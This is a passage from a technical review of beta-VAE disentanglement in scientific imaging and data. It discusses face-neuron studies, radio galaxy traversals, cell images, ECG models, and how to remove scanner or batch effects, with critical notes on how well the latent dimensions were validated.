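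The broad pattern of results also held for 62 faces that the monkeys saw but the models had never trained on. The researchers also predicted 12 latent dimensions from 12 single neurons, one for each, and the β-VAE's decoder turned these predictions into recognisable versions of the new faces. The ordinary VAE and a plain autoencoder needed 27 and 30 neurons, respectively. When 300 people ranked the pictures, they rated the β-VAE's better than the autoencoder's and about as good as the VAE's.

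The names of the dimensions have weaker support. Another 300 people looked at traversals of 11 dimensions and chose a label for each from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% agreed on a label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance, but agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5%. Some people were split between similar labels, such as gender and hair length. A neuron that follows the "gender" dimension is evidence that the dimension is not arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether the dimension tracks gender or hair length.

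The photographs also had unusually little nuisance variation to encode, because they were greyscale, frontal and centred on a plain grey background, with normal lighting and no beards or hats. MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm are similarly controlled, but Michlo and colleagues cite the study that introduced MPI3D as evidence that codes learned from synthetic images often do not transfer well to real ones.

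The face models also left a lot out. Only about 10% of the neurons had a single dimension that explained more than half as much as the hand-built model's 50 dimensions did. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (2024), a follow-up on human brains, notes that its learned dimensions did not seem to represent fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose. This is expected from the pixel arithmetic, because such details change few pixels, but the paper does not settle whether the model or the dataset was responsible.

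### Radio galaxies, named from traversals

*Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* trained a β-VAE with eight latent dimensions on images from Radio Galaxy Zoo, a citizen-science project. It set β to 2.3, partly by eye and partly because the KL term and the encoder's average log-variance, plotted against β, crossed at about that value. The crossing point depends on how each curve is scaled, so the visual judgement is probably the stronger justification.

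That judgement was about nuisance variation. At much lower values of β, the model produced sharper galaxies but often reproduced background artefacts. At higher values it smoothed away hotspots, the small bright patches at the ends of some galaxies' jets. Astronomers use hotspots, among other signs, to tell the two main classes of radio galaxy apart, so here too a small but important feature was among the first details lost.

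In the traversals, the astronomers recognised the distance between a galaxy's core and its lobes, a difference in brightness between the lobes, elongation, and orientation. Other dimensions produced irregular changes that they could not name, which they thought might be noise or a blend of features. Orientation is easy to name, but astronomers can learn little about a galaxy from it because it depends on how the galaxy happens to lie on the sky.

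The paper doesn't check any of these names against a measurement. It uses measured angular sizes only to colour a map of a different network's code. Correlating those sizes with the "separation" and "elongation" dimensions on held-out galaxies would have been a simple test. The paper instead tests whether β-VAE reconstructions are useful as extra training images for a classifier, which would not show what any one dimension means. With the full set of image alterations, accuracy was 84.6% with or without the reconstructions. When random rotation was removed from that set, accuracy was 89.6% with the reconstructions and 87.6% without them.

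### Cells sorted by the way they lie

A β-VAE can also miss the property of interest almost completely. *A multi-encoder variational autoencoder controls multiple transformational features in single-cell image analysis* (Ternes, Dane and colleagues, 2022) used 15,898 microscope images of human breast cells, stained to show one protein. The protein was mostly along the outer membrane in control cells, but more diffuse and gathered near the nucleus in cells changed by growth factors. A useful code would separate these two groups.

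The ordinary VAE's dimensions followed the cell's rotation and its polar orientation (roughly, which way the cell is flipped). The β-VAE's dimensions were also strongly correlated with both, and it separated the groups no better. Its results varied widely with β. Raising β is unlikely to remove these correlations, because the dimensions that change the most pixels are the last to collapse.

Ternes and colleagues compared three ways of keeping the known nuisance out of the code:

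- **Supplying it to the decoder.** The decoder receives the angle separately, so the code has no need to store it. The groups separated somewhat better, but the code still contained the angle. One likely reason is that the decoder can only use the supplied angle if it learns to redraw the whole cell at any rotation, and nothing forces it to.
- **Correcting the target.** The encoder receives a rotated cell, and the decoder has to produce the upright version. Storing the angle then brings no benefit. This worked for rotation, but when the target corrected rotation and polar orientation together, the reconstructions were poor.
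- **Using several encoders.** In the multi-encoder VAE, each encoder handles one transformation, and all of them feed a shared code from which one decoder draws the corrected cell. Both nuisances dropped out of the code and the reconstructions stayed coherent.

The multi-encoder version took 64 seconds per pass through the data, about a fifth longer than the 53 to 54 seconds the others took. The larger drawback is that someone has to list the nuisances and be able to correct each one in the images. The method also discards everything on the list. In a larger experiment with 73,134 cells, that included cell size and shape, which another biologist might want to study.

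After looking at cells from different regions of the new code, the researchers also defined a measurement, the "radial slope", which records whether the stain gets stronger or weaker towards the membrane. They computed it directly from the images, and it separated the two groups better than cell size or average brightness did. The slope describes regions of the code, not a single dimension. The researchers checked it on the same images that had suggested the idea, but anyone can now test it on new cells.

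Participants in a hackathon later trained similar models on the same type of cell. *Addressing persistent challenges in digital image analysis of cancer tissue* (2025) reports that uninformative features confounded most of the VAEs, including the β-VAE, and that the multi-encoder VAE was the exception.

Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Variational-Autoencoder-Based Analysis of Morphological Representations in Magnetic-Nanoparticle-Treated Macrophages*, had more success with a plain β-VAE. They used 32 dimensions, β = 6 and 2,000 images of immune cells, half of them treated with magnetic nanoparticles. For each dimension, they divided the difference between the two groups' means by the standard deviation, then ran traversals on the dimensions with the largest values. They interpreted the resulting changes as an expanding membrane, a shift in central density and a distorted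 shape.

The group difference provides information that a traversal alone cannot. But any other difference between the two sets of images, such as focus, could also produce it, and the study used the same 2,000 images for training, ranking and naming. Its descriptions of the top dimension of a β-TCVAE also conflict, with the treated cells shifting towards higher values in one passage and lower values in another.

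Hwang and colleagues also tried a multi-encoder VAE, but their decoder reconstructs the original image rather than a corrected one, so the latent code must still include the cell's orientation.

### Heartbeats tested on held-out patients

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) allow better checks, because hospitals hold millions of them along with the patients' records. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) trained β-VAEs on 1,169,387 ECGs from 189,542 patients. They reduced each recording to one typical heartbeat, aligned at its main peak, which removes timing differences before training. They used Burgess and colleagues' rising capacity target, with four different final values, instead of a fixed β.

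They then predicted age and sex from the mean code in a held-out test set, once with a linear model and once with a small neural network. For sex, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random woman and a random man in the correct order, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Final capacity | Active dimensions | Age error in years: linear | Age error in years: network | Sex AUC: linear | Sex AUC: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
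| 25 nats | 18 | 10.85 | 9.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50 nats | 23 | 10.49 | 9.29 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100 nats | 29 | 10.17 | 8.93 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 200 nats | 51 | 10.07 | 8.52 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The table shows that the options that are easier to interpret are less accurate. Compared with the network using all 51 dimensions, using only 18, which leaves fewer to inspect, reduces accuracy by 1.2 years. Keeping all 51 but using a linear model, whose weights are easy to read, reduces it by 1.6 years. The smallest model also failed to capture some peaks of the QRS complex and the shape of the wave that follows it.

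The gap between the linear model and the network may mean that the dimensions are partly entangled, as Patlatzoglou and colleagues interpret it, but a curved relationship between the dimensions and the predicted variable would also produce a gap. For example, if a dimension encoded only one interval in the heartbeat but rose with age only after 60, a linear model would predict age badly from it.

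A second network, trained to interpret the code, links labels to latent dimensions in both directions, so it can draw how a typical heartbeat changes with age. The drawing showed a weaker QRS complex and longer intervals, which agrees with what cardiologists already know. This is a good check on the code as a whole, but "age" here is a pattern across many dimensions, and the held-out scores do not confirm a name for any one of them. Comparing individual dimensions with intervals that ECG machines routinely measure, such as the length of the QRS complex, could test such names.

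### Taking the scanner or batch out of the code

Medical scans often vary with the equipment as well as the patient. *Generative Latent Representations of 3D Brain MRI for Multi-Task Downstream Analysis* (2026) finds that a VAE's codes for brain scans separate by dataset, and suggests that scanners, protocols and demographics contribute to this. If patients and controls come from different sites, a dimension that appears to encode the disease may encode the site.

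Pan, Seeböck and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement of Biological and Technical Factors via Latent Space Rotation*, had data that allowed a cleaner separation. A CT scanner's software can build two images from one scan, one with a soft kernel (a smoothing filter) and one with a hard kernel (a sharpening filter). The anatomy in the two images is identical, so any difference between their codes must come from the kernel. The researchers used an ordinary autoencoder with a 512-number code and trained a classifier to distinguish pairs that differed in kernel from pairs that differed in location. The classifier's weights gave them one technical direction. They added further directions from the remaining differences, typically for a total of 30, and removed all of these directions from the code.

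After the removal, the results of sorting lung patches into tissue types agreed better between the soft and hard images, by 19% on one measure. A classifier's reported accuracy in identifying the kernel was 91.6% from the technical directions and 61.4% from the whole code. This gap shows that the kernel was easier to find in the technical directions, but it doesn't show that the kernel was absent from the rest of the code. The technical directions are a linear function of the whole code, so a linear classifier on the whole code could in principle do equally well.

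A β-VAE with 64 dimensions and β = 0.05 gave less stable tissue types than the autoencoder, even when the researchers kept only the half of its dimensions that differed least between kernels. However, the β-VAE was trained on only 100,000 patches, while the autoencoder was trained on about 3 million pairs. The main drawback of Pan and colleagues' method is that it needs two reconstructions of the same scan, which many archives will not have.

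With labels for the scanner settings, a model can learn separate codes for anatomy and acquisition. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) did this for brain MRI, but the code intended for anatomy still contained information about the scanner. Scanner hardware accounted for 13.7% of the variance in the raw images and 11.0% in the anatomy code. A classifier identified the scanning protocol from the anatomy code with a balanced accuracy of 0.425, compared with 0.911 from one of the acquisition codes.

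In gene expression data, the usual unwanted source of variation is the batch in which a laboratory processed the cells. *Interpretable generative deep learning* describes how scVI, a VAE for such data, gives the decoder the batch label along with the code. The code then doesn't need to store the batch, and storing it there would add to the KL term. The same approach failed for rotated cells, but a batch effect that mostly shifts expression levels should be much easier for a decoder to apply than a rotation.

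The drawback appears when batch and biology are correlated. Suppose half of all cells are diseased, but they make up 90% of one batch and 10% of the other. The variance of disease status is 0.25 overall and only 0.09 within each batch, so the batch label already explains 64% of it. Only the remaining 36% is left for the code to store, and in the linear model the disease dimension collapses at 36% of the β at which it would otherwise collapse. If all the diseased cells are in one batch, nothing is left for the code to store. A high β is risky for such data even without this correlation. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* argues that strong compression suits images, where many pixels are redundant, but can discard real signal from tables of numbers.

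Labels for a small share of the data can replace some of these assumptions. *Semi-supervised disentangled representation learning for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2026) trains separate encoders for batch, cell type and everything else, with labels for as few as 5% of the cells. It reports recovering cell types and removing batch effects better than scVI. The method still requires some labelling, and it separates only the labelled factors.

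Training with labels can also give a dimension a chosen meaning. *An Explainable Framework for the Relationship between Dementia and Metabolism Patterns* (2026) trains a VAE with eight dimensions on brain scans and adds a term that rewards correlation between the first dimension and patients' scores on a test of cognitive decline. Because training rewards this correlation, it can only be confirmed on patients outside the training set. The term's weight also needs tuning. When it was too small, the dimension did not follow dementia, and when it was too large, the code became uninformative.
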